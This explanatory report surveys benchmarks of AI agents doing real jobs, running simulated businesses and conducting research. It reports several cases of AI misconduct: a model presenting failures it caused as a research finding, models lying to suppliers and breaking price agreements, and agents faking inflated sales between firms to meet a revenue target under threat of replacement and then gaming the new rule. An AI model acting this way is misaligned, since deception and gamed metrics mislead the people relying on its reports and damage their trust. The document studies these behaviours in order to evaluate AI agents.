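*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,488 paid jobs that the expenses company Expensify had posted on the freelance site Upwork. The jobs paid a million dollars in total, from $50 for a small fix to $32,000 for a new feature. These prices give some indication of difficulty. For example, Expensify first offered $1,000 for better checks on postcodes, and raised the offer to $8,000 over four weeks before anyone solved the problem.

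In about half of the jobs, the agent writes code. Engineers wrote tests for these jobs that click and type in the finished application as a user would, which makes it harder for a faulty fix to pass. In the rest, the agent reads several freelancers' proposals and gets credit if it picks the same one as the manager who ran the original job. This takes technical judgement, but it isn't strategic planning, because the goal and the budget are already settled.

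The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26.2 per cent of the coding jobs in the public half of the benchmark. It "earned" a much larger share of the money on offer there, $208,050 of $500,800, because it did better at choosing proposals than at writing code. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) reported 81.4 per cent on the public coding jobs. Expensify's code is on the internet, so newer models may have seen some of the answers. No client accepted or paid for the agents' work. A computer grades it, and the dollar total reflects what the jobs were worth when people did them.

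*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, covers much more than software. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which are taken from their own work in 44 occupations, including software developers, nurses and financial managers. A typical task supplies files and requires a finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

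In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons on a public set of 220 tasks. By March 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 83.0 per cent for its new model. OpenAI has called this style of marking, with private tasks and trained reviewers, an expensive but increasingly necessary alternative to automated tests.

A score of 83 per cent doesn't mean the model could do 83 per cent of these people's jobs. Somebody has already worked out what the task is and gathered the files, which in many jobs is much of the work. The judges also see only the document, so they can tell whether a manager's plan is clear and well argued, but not whether it would have worked.

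### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is a more demanding test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 complete projects from freelancers, each with the client's instructions and the work the freelancer delivered. The projects cover fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video production. They took people over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, according to Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs*. The average project took more than 25 hours and was worth nearly $600.

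Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the later results, which reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. The last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

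| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The last three models ran with a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a project step by step, and this may explain part of the rise. The cause makes no difference to a client, who would use the best combination of model and scaffold available, but it matters to a forecaster who wants to know how fast the models alone are improving.

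The low completion rates also make the early rankings unreliable. When the leader completes six projects, one lucky result can change the order. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is harder to explain by luck, but with 240 projects, its true completion rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 20 per cent.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, where it knows exactly what it expects. Anson Ho, a researcher there, started this by giving agents some of his own tasks in *How close is AI to taking my job?*. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

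Epoch then widened the trial in October 2026, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

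Epoch marked the results against the criteria it would use to judge an employee's work. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of these criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, so the score does not mean that AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the job.

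The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that requires judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures, which its own set-up had caused, as an important finding about the models, and an employer who trusted the report could have planned months of research around a false result.

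Newer models tested in November did not meet the standard for an employee either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on real Epoch tasks. All six fell short, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

### Rankings and levels

A test can rank models correctly and still give a false idea of how much work they can do. METR does not dispute that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, and SWE-bench Verified did separate the models of 2024 from those of 2025. If every score were twice as high as it should be, the ranking would stay the same, but a forecast based on those scores of how many programmers a company will need could be badly wrong.

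Small differences in score are less reliable, even for ranking models. In October, GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, but the two were roughly level on Epoch's own tasks. When models recall the answers, as on SWE-bench Verified, even a larger lead may reflect their training data.

A forecaster estimating the current level of AI ability needs a test whose pass mark is close to the standard of the person who would use the work. The Remote Labor Index comes closest for whole freelance projects, GDPval for short, well-specified office tasks, and METR's review for small open-source fixes. FrontierCode aims at the same standard as METR's review, but nobody has yet shown that its scores match maintainers' decisions. Epoch's trial gives a realistic level, but it covers only 11 tasks at one research organisation, which is too few to support firm conclusions about other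 employers. SWE-Lancer prices its jobs realistically, but its automated pass mark raises the same doubts about level as SWE-bench Verified does.

The scores differ so much because the tests cover different work. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83 per cent of GDPval comparisons, while the later GPT-5.5 matched freelancers on 6.3 per cent of projects. The freelance projects are longer, and many require video, animation or design files. Forecasters should therefore use the GDPval figure for office reports and the freelance figure for freelance animation, rather than average the two.

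It is tempting to convert an old benchmark into usable work with a simple correction:

share of tasks with acceptable work = share that pass the tests × share of passing work that people accept

If an agent passes 70 per cent of coding tests and maintainers accept half of what passes, 35 per cent of its attempts are usable. But the acceptance rate varies from model to model. The most recent model in METR's review dates from September 2025, so applying the review's figure of one half to a model from late 2026 would be a guess.

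### Will the next model fix it?

Some of these failures are narrow and may disappear within one generation of models, which is the strongest reason not to read too much into them. METR doubts that its results reveal a basic limit, and expects better instructions to solve many of the problems with style and project conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out about four months after Claude Opus 4, and most of its improvement in maintainers' reviews was in code quality. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

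Such changes can come suddenly when work has to meet several requirements at once. If there are ten requirements and an agent meets each one independently 65 per cent of the time, it meets all ten in only about 1 per cent of attempts. At 90 per cent per requirement, it meets all ten in 35 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent, in 90 per cent. An employer who counts only finished work would see almost nothing for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if the agent had been improving steadily. Real failures tend to occur together, so the actual rise is less steep, but marks for partial success can still give an earlier warning than the number of acceptable results.

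The same arithmetic can produce long delays. If an agent meets nine requirements every time and the tenth only 5 per cent of the time, its average mark is above 90 per cent, but almost none of its work is usable. That changes only when the agent gets better at the tenth requirement. In Epoch's trial, the hardest requirements involved judgement, such as noticing that a surprising result comes from a badly designed experiment. Coding style is much easier to check automatically than the value of an experiment, so a quick improvement in badly written code would be weak evidence that models will soon design good experiments.

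## What can simulated businesses show about AI planning?

In a business simulation, researchers can compare different plans for the same firm under nearly the same conditions, which they can't do with a real bakery. An AI agent runs a software version of a firm for simulated months or years, and other AI models then run the same firm from the same starting point. A simulated year can take about an hour.

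Designers of simulated businesses include features that make real planning hard. They hide important facts, such as how much customers would pay, so the agent has to infer them from sales. Spending often pays off only weeks or months later, and an agent that invests too much too soon goes bankrupt. Decisions also affect one another. For example, advertising achieves little if the product is too poor to keep new customers. The final score is usually an amount of money, so no expert has to judge whether the plan was wise.

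### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, started this line of research in 2025 with Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

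An agent starts with $500. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished with about $5,700, while Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could reach roughly $63,000. In a second version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in the August results, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. A balance in the Arena also depends on how the rivals play, so Opus 5's result can't be compared directly with Fable 5's.

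Newer models don't always do better. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than earlier Claude models and wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

Running a vending machine is a limited test of planning because feedback comes quickly. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) points out that an agent that sets the wrong price sees its sales drop the next day. Several simulations from 2026 have longer delays.

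### CEO-Bench: 500 days at a software company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash the company holds after 500 simulated days. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It calls these tools from Python programs it writes, and it can search a 19-table database of payments, cancellations, support requests and other records. At the start of each simulated week, it loses its history of past actions and keeps only a memory file it has written.

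Suppose the agent decides to spend $6,000 a day on improving the product for one of the 26 customer groups. Its cash falls immediately. Each day's spending raises the quality of the product for that group by

quality gain = k × log(1 + daily spending / $5,000)

where k is a constant. The logarithm means that returns diminish, so doubling the spending to $12,000 a day would raise the gain by only about 55 per cent.

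Customers pay every 30 days. On that day, each one compares the quality they experience with the quality they require at the current price, and cancels if no plan is good enough. By the time the first month's customers decide, the agent has spent $180,000, or 18 per cent of its starting cash. If the product is now good enough, these customers stay and their satisfaction slowly builds. This improves the company's reputation with that group, so each dollar of advertising attracts more potential customers.

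The same decision can also go wrong, because new customers use more computing capacity, and if the agent hasn't bought enough, the service slows down and quality falls. Competitors copy part of the improvement, and their own launches make customers more demanding. The agent sees payments, cancellations and complaints, but not customers' satisfaction or the quality they require. So when more people cancel in the tenth week, it has to work out whether the cause is the price, the overloaded service or a competitor.

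Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table gives half of them.

| Model | Cash at the end of its best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 | 414 |
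| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0 | 3 of 3 | 136 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 | 36 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with. The best-run column makes unreliable models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million at one point in its best run, then lost nearly all of it.

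Chen and colleagues note on the project page that one of Fable 5's three runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 handled some requests in the other two. The stopped run is probably the one listed in the table as a bankruptcy.

The stronger models planned in a recognisable sense. In Fable 5's best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 while it invested, then grew twentyfold. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weak models did, and wrote more if-then plans in their notes.

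Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, and no model they tested finished it with more than its starting cash. They conclude that most models struggle even with short-term goals. But 50 days may be too short for the investments to pay off, since on day 30 even the best 500-day run was far below its starting balance.

### YC-Bench: clients that can't be trusted

In YC-Bench, from April 2026, an agent runs a small company for a simulated year. It has $200,000 and eight employees, and earns money from contracts. About a third of clients offer good pay, but once the agent accepts their contracts, the simulator at least triples the work, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failed jobs. It sees just the last 20 turns of its history, so it will lose track of them unless it writes their names in its notes.

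Twelve models had three runs each, and five made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million. GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. These three accepted far fewer bad contracts than the rest. The designers compare the models with a script that always takes the highest-paying job and assigns every employee to it without checking the client's record.

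Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged only $103,000 and went bankrupt twice. Early in one run, it wrote a rule in its notes to do one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. But their instructions to every agent include "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible", so Sonnet was partly following instructions when it accepted four tasks.

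### FM-Bench: rival football clubs

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has an agent manage a football club for 20 simulated years. The agent uses 26 tools to buy and sell players, negotiate contracts, invest in facilities and pick teams, acting at roughly 340 to 400 points during the game. It can't see players' true ability, and scouts' reports are permanently biased. The score combines trophies, growth in the club's net worth and the value of the squad.

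In the solo version, the other 15 clubs follow scripts. Of the 15 models, Fable 5 had the highest average over three differently generated worlds, at 90.9 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 36.9. A sensible hand-written script scored 17.1, doing nothing scored −0.9, and acting at random scored −17.2. A script that could read the hidden facts scored 95.5.

The length of the game affects which models rank highest. In one of the three worlds, DeepSeek V4 Pro led after both five and ten years but finished 12th. The rank correlation with final scores was only 0.19 for scores at year five, but 0.78 for scores at year 15 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation).

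In the Arena version, 15 models and the hand-written script compete in one league. Fable 5 won again, but Kimi K2.6 dropped from second to ninth. Ten models won the league at least once, because rivals bid for the leader's players. Opus 4.8 started with 100 million credits to spend on players. It wrote in its notes that it should invest its idle cash, but finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent.

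### What three other tests add

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates an import-export shop using real listings from the trading site Alibaba.com, with tariffs, shipping and legal approvals. It tested 15 models ten times each, starting each run with $80,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, $188,488, and 51 per cent of all runs lost money.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers that depend on one another. An AI agent runs each business for 90 days, and the model under test runs one of the roasters. In the November 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned $15,925 on average and GPT-6 Astra $14,369, well ahead of the other six models. Sonnet's advantage came largely from bargaining down the farms' prices, so much of its profit came at their expense.

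The third test, from *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), is also called CEO-Bench but is unrelated to the software company test. A model reads conflicting advice from four executives and decides how to move money between a firm's divisions. Fixed rules score the plan itself, including whether it is bold enough for the firm's situation, so the score depends on the designers' idea of good strategy. Five models, most of them small, each tried 13 scenarios once. The top score was 73.9, but two models did far better on the scenarios the designers considered hardest than on the easy ones, which casts doubt on the scale.

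### How good is a good score?

A simple script makes the scores easier to interpret, but the scripts differ in how much help they had.

| Simulation | Best model | Script | What the script had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench (software company) | $12.6 million | $15.8 million | Best of 24 versions, with some hidden facts |
| FM-Bench (solo) | 90.9 points | 17.1 points | Visible facts only |
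| Business Arena | $188,488 | $436,195 | Visible facts only, with an expert-designed strategy |
| CoffeeBench | $15,925 | $3,163 | Visible facts only |

No model beat a simple script at running the software company, but Chen and colleagues chose that script by trying 24 versions in the same simulated world that they used for the test. The script also always bought the most effective advertising for its customers, while the models had to discover which advertising that was. The result shows that a simple strategy can do well, but not that a person with the same information as the models would have found it.

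Business Arena gives better evidence that the models miss opportunities, because its expert-designed strategy used only information the agents could also obtain. The strategy estimated demand from public evidence and sales, and adjusted its prices, advertising and stock to match. However, it was a program written in advance, so this is not a comparison with a person running the shop for the first time.

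There is little evidence of how well people do in these simulations. IntuitionLabs gives a human result of $844 for the original Vending-Bench, which leading models easily beat. The $63,000 for the current version is a calculation, not a result a person achieved. Wang and colleagues had six people play FM-Bench for the first time. Four lost their jobs for good and scored less than the hand-written script. The other two scored 74.6 and 60.0, which would put them near the bottom of the models' table. Nobody has tested enough experienced managers on any of these simulations to set a standard.

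### Planning or coding?

An agent running the software company writes programs to analyse its data and carry out its decisions. Chen and colleagues intended this, since a real chief executive also needs data analysis. But it is a problem for a forecaster who wants to track coding and planning separately, because a model could rank higher just by improving at programming.

CoffeeBench gives some evidence that programming helps models run a simulated business. GPT-6 Astra issued over half of its business commands from a trading script it had written, and Sonnet 5.5 also wrote helper programs. When Sugiura and colleagues set the models to think less, both stopped writing scripts and their profits fell sharply. But thinking less probably also made their business decisions worse, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coding.

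The scaffold also affects earnings, so a low score can reflect the scaffold as much as the model's planning. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol earned less at the software company when they worked through their developers' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than through a minimal scaffold. They took fewer steps per simulated day with these tools, perhaps because the tools' built-in instructions are meant for software engineering.

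FM-Bench separates planning from coding better than the other simulations do, because its agents manage a club by calling ready-made tools and writing notes. Designers of the other simulations could give every model the same finished analysis programs and see whether the ranking changed.

### Profits that don't come from good planning

An agent can also make money from a flaw in the simulator. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues argue that such a supplier may reward promises that no real one would believe. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer from a competitor. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes. It broke 11 price agreements with its rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Some of these tactics might work in real life until somebody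 checked or sued, but the simulated year ends before a bad reputation does much harm.

Sugiura and colleagues tested for accounting tricks directly. They told both coffee roasters that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue in 30 days. When GPT-6 Astra ran both, the two firms sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and each recorded $30,000 in revenue. They did this in all three runs. Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part when it ran the second roaster.

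When given a profit target instead, the two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a single kilogram for $12,000. Each recorded its sale as profit and kept its expensive purchase on the books as stock. The designers then added a rule that values leftover stock at recent market prices, excluding sales between firms that buy from and sell to each other. Inflated trades then occurred in one run in three, down from three in three. The agents looked for the highest price the new rule allowed and traded at it. A one-sentence warning about audits or fraud stopped the inflated trades, and Sugiura and colleagues saw none in the main test, where the agents had no target.

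Pan and colleagues checked Business Arena for shortcuts by comparing sensible strategies with careless and exploitative ones. The sensible strategies did better in all five areas they tested. For example, choosing products by evidence of demand earned $63,600 more than either buying in bulk without looking or buying only the cheapest goods. However, the check covers only the shortcuts the designers thought of, and agents may find others.

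A fixed end date can reward plans that would harm a business meant to last. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left well before day 500. This didn't lower their scores, because only cash counted, but an owner who wanted the company to last would call it a failure. FM-Bench limits this problem by including the value of the club and squad in its score, but models that cut long-term investment in the last few years still tended to score higher. Wang and colleagues treat this as a planning skill, which it is within the game, but few real firms know when they will close.

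### How much do a few runs establish?

If a model goes bankrupt in one of three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true bankruptcy rate is about 1 to 91 per cent. All three runs at the software company took place in the same simulated world, so they provide little evidence of how a model would cope with different customers or competitors. FM-Bench uses three worlds, and four models' scores varied by more than 20 points from one world to another. Fable 5's average lead over Kimi K2.6 was only 2.5 points, which could easily be luck.

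Rankings are much more reliable with ten runs. When Pan and colleagues split their runs into two groups of five, the rankings from the two groups had a correlation of 0.90. But all ten runs used the same market conditions, so the ranking may not hold in a different market. Cost discourages larger samples. Fable 5's best run at the software company cost $265, so 30 runs at that price would cost about $8,000 for one model.

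Rankings from different simulators often disagree. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first of 15 models in Business Arena but tenth of 12 in YC-Bench, where it went bankrupt in two of three runs. The rank correlation between FM-Bench's solo table and the software company simulator is only 0.18 across the 11 models they share. The software company simulator and Business Arena agree more closely, with a correlation of about 0.65 across nine shared models. Agents can write programs in both, so coding skill may partly explain the closer agreement, but with so few models the difference between the two correlations could also be chance.

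Some disagreement is reasonable, because running a football club and importing goods take different skills. But it means no single simulator can represent "strategic planning" in general.

### Is there a trend to extend?

None of these tests yet supports a trend line like the one for coding. Most of them appeared in 2026 and cover models from a short period. Vending-Bench has the longest history, but its second version changed the task and the scoring. The Arena's scores depend on which models compete.

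Money is also a poor scale for ability. At the simulated software company, the best results for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in order of release, were $0.07 million, $2.4 million and $12.6 million. These figures are weak evidence of explosive progress, because each is the best of only three runs and profits compound, so a slightly better decision early on can multiply the final balance. On Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7.

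METR's time horizon measures tasks by the hours a skilled person needs, so simulated time can't substitute for it. The two people who finished FM-Bench's 20 simulated years took four hours and ten hours. On METR's scale, the whole game would count as a task of a few hours.

To measure a usable trend, researchers would need to have older and newer models run the same firms with the same scaffold, in many simulated worlds that developers hadn't used for training. They would also need experienced people to run those firms for comparison. Pan and colleagues suggest that records from Business Arena could help train future agents, but a model trained that way might improve quickly at the game without planning any better elsewhere. Success in a simulator also may not carry over to a real business. When Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small office shop, it lost money in the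 first phase, partly by selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

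## Does AI planning hold up against real outcomes?

The designers of a business simulation decide which plans succeed, whereas customers decide in a real market and other experts decide in research. Judgments from customers and experts take longer and cost more to collect, so there are fewer of them. In the studies so far, AI models were good at predicting which ventures would attract money, had mixed effects as advisers to business owners, and did badly at directing a research project.

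### Forecasting which ventures succeed

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked large language models and people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps pay for new products before they reach the market. Each project had a fundraising goal of at least $10,000.

Csaszar and colleagues used only projects that launched after every model's training data ended, so that no model could have been trained on the results. They collected all the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, and archived them publicly before anyone knew the results.

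Models and people worked from the same 500-word project summaries, which left out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. The number of comparisons each project won determined its place in that model's ranking. 346 managers made three comparisons each, which the researchers combined into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects, on camera and without digital help.

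| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

With 19 models and three investors, the best model's score is more likely to reflect luck than the best investor's, and the gap between the two falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. But the average correlation across all the models was 0.51, still higher than the best investor's. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 more projects, with models only. The correlations were slightly lower, and the order of the models was only moderately similar (a correlation of 0.54), so the contest is better evidence about models in general than about which one to use.

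Ranking projects well overall is also different from picking the biggest winner. One project raised $481,926, about 36 per cent of the money that all 30 raised, so an investor choosing five projects most needed to include it. The managers' top five raised 85 per cent of what the best possible five raised, although the managers' full ranking was hardly better than chance. The best investor's top five raised only 50 per cent.

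Coding skill seems to have had little to do with how accurately the models forecast. Scores on a programming test accounted for about 9 per cent of the differences in forecasting accuracy, compared with 32 per cent for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning. Two Claude models ranked near the bottom among the models, even though they were among the leaders on most standard benchmarks. Nineteen models are too few for firm conclusions, but these results provide no reason to assume that a model that codes better will also have better business judgement.

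Predicting a winner is only one part of planning. The bakery owner choosing between a second shop and new ovens makes a similar forecast, but someone first has to think of those options. The owner then has to commit the savings, hire people, and change course if a rival opens across the road. A Kickstarter forecaster does none of this, and the forecast doesn't affect the result. Csaszar and colleagues note that they did not test situations in which competitors react or in which success depends on how well a firm carries out its plan. The results also came within weeks, and money raised on Kickstarter doesn't show whether a company later delivered its product or made a profit.

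### Advice to business owners

An early trial in Kenya measured what happens when business owners can act on AI advice. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues randomly gave 640 entrepreneurs either an AI business assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The assistant ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

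Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15 per cent, while struggling owners lost nearly 10 per cent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. If the two groups were equal in size and earnings, those effects would average to a gain of about 2.5 per cent, which is much too small to detect among 640 businesses with very different profits.

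Struggling owners did worse with the assistant, although Columbia Business School notes that they might have been expected to gain the most because they had the most room to improve. Both groups asked the assistant for advice. MIT Sloan Management Review attributes the losses to weaker owners following generic or misleading advice that they lacked the judgement to reject. This explanation is less certain than the effects because the researchers randomly assigned the assistant but not the owners' judgement.

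The quality of an owner's questions may also matter. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four newer models, including GPT-5.1, 30 management problems. The advice improved when people first cleared up ambiguities in the question. When a manager's instructions rested on a false assumption, some models challenged it and others went along. A weaker owner who asks a vague question based on a mistaken belief could therefore get worse advice than a stronger owner using the same model. An automated grader scored the advice, and no business acted on it.

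Newer field experiments measure sales more precisely, but the AI in them sells to customers rather than advising the owner. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), an AI sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent across 85 shopping websites, compared with having no agent. It cost 1.8 per cent as much per conversation as human sales staff, and the results ruled out the agent performing more than 7 per cent worse than the staff. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers seven uses of AI at an online retailer, including a pre-purchase chatbot tested with 44,000 consumers. A retailer can run experiments this large because each customer is a separate observation. Testing strategies with that many observations would require 44,000 firms, because a strategy applies to a whole firm.

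The Kenyan pattern doesn't hold for every kind of work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a customer-support trial in which the most skilled staff did slightly worse with AI. It also describes a trial with 40 sales agents and 3,144 customers in which skilled agents gained the most from an AI assistant, as in Kenya.

*Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) is closer to planning. In this study, 30 entrepreneurs at a small business centre used an AI tool called BizChat to write business plans. The researchers studied usage records and interviewed ten of the entrepreneurs, which can show how people use such a tool but not whether it makes their businesses more profitable. The Kenyan trial therefore remains the more useful evidence on profit, but it tested a model that is now more than three years old, so its 15 per cent gain and 10 per cent loss may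 not apply to the models of late 2026.

### Experts judge AI research

Research projects and business plans both require people to choose a direction, divide a limited budget and recognise when an approach has failed. Experts can judge the result of a research project within days, so research is a practical place to study these decisions, although it usually lacks a rival who responds to each move.

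METR included some of these decisions in its November 2026 update, alongside the coding tasks it uses for time horizons. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The test designs have improved from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A design can apparently meet METR's bar without being one its staff would use.

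METR (2026) had found a similar contrast in June, when it evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

The most detailed evidence comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the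 original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to do things such as fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

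The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early ones. The problems began when the first experiments failed. In the persona project, the agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but chose one after five hours. In the other project, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It used its remaining time, more than 100 hours, to argue that no good detector could exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

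The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious, mixed in with minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and most of the same problems appeared. The new agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

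Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, which they disclose as a possible bias. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits what Fable 5 can do in advanced AI research. But the main criticisms, such as that a sweeping conclusion rested on a few small tests, would apply to a human author too.

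### Does judgement lag, or is it just harder to measure?

One explanation for these failures is that developers can't easily train AI to have good judgement, because it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good one, whereas code can be tested quickly. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

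The business results partly support this explanation. The sales agent in *Selling in the Wild* learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations, and a shop soon knows whether a customer has bought something. The models in the Kickstarter contest could have learned what attracts buyers from the many descriptions of past products in their training data. Written records of researchers deciding to give up on an idea halfway through a project are probably much rarer.

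Slow feedback can't be the whole explanation, because METR's models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, a task that doesn't require waiting years for a result. Models may struggle with it because experts disagree about the right answer, so developers have no reliable score to train on.

Another possibility is that judgement is improving steadily, but the tests don't show it well. Kinniment and colleagues argue that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly while becoming harder to measure, and METR's ratings for test design rose within a year. Pass-or-fail grading can hide such gains. When Kirgis and colleagues first ran their two projects without the model's extended reasoning, the papers were so poor that the team didn't ask the original authors to review them. With extended reasoning, the literature reviews and writing were much better, but the papers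 still weren't accepted.

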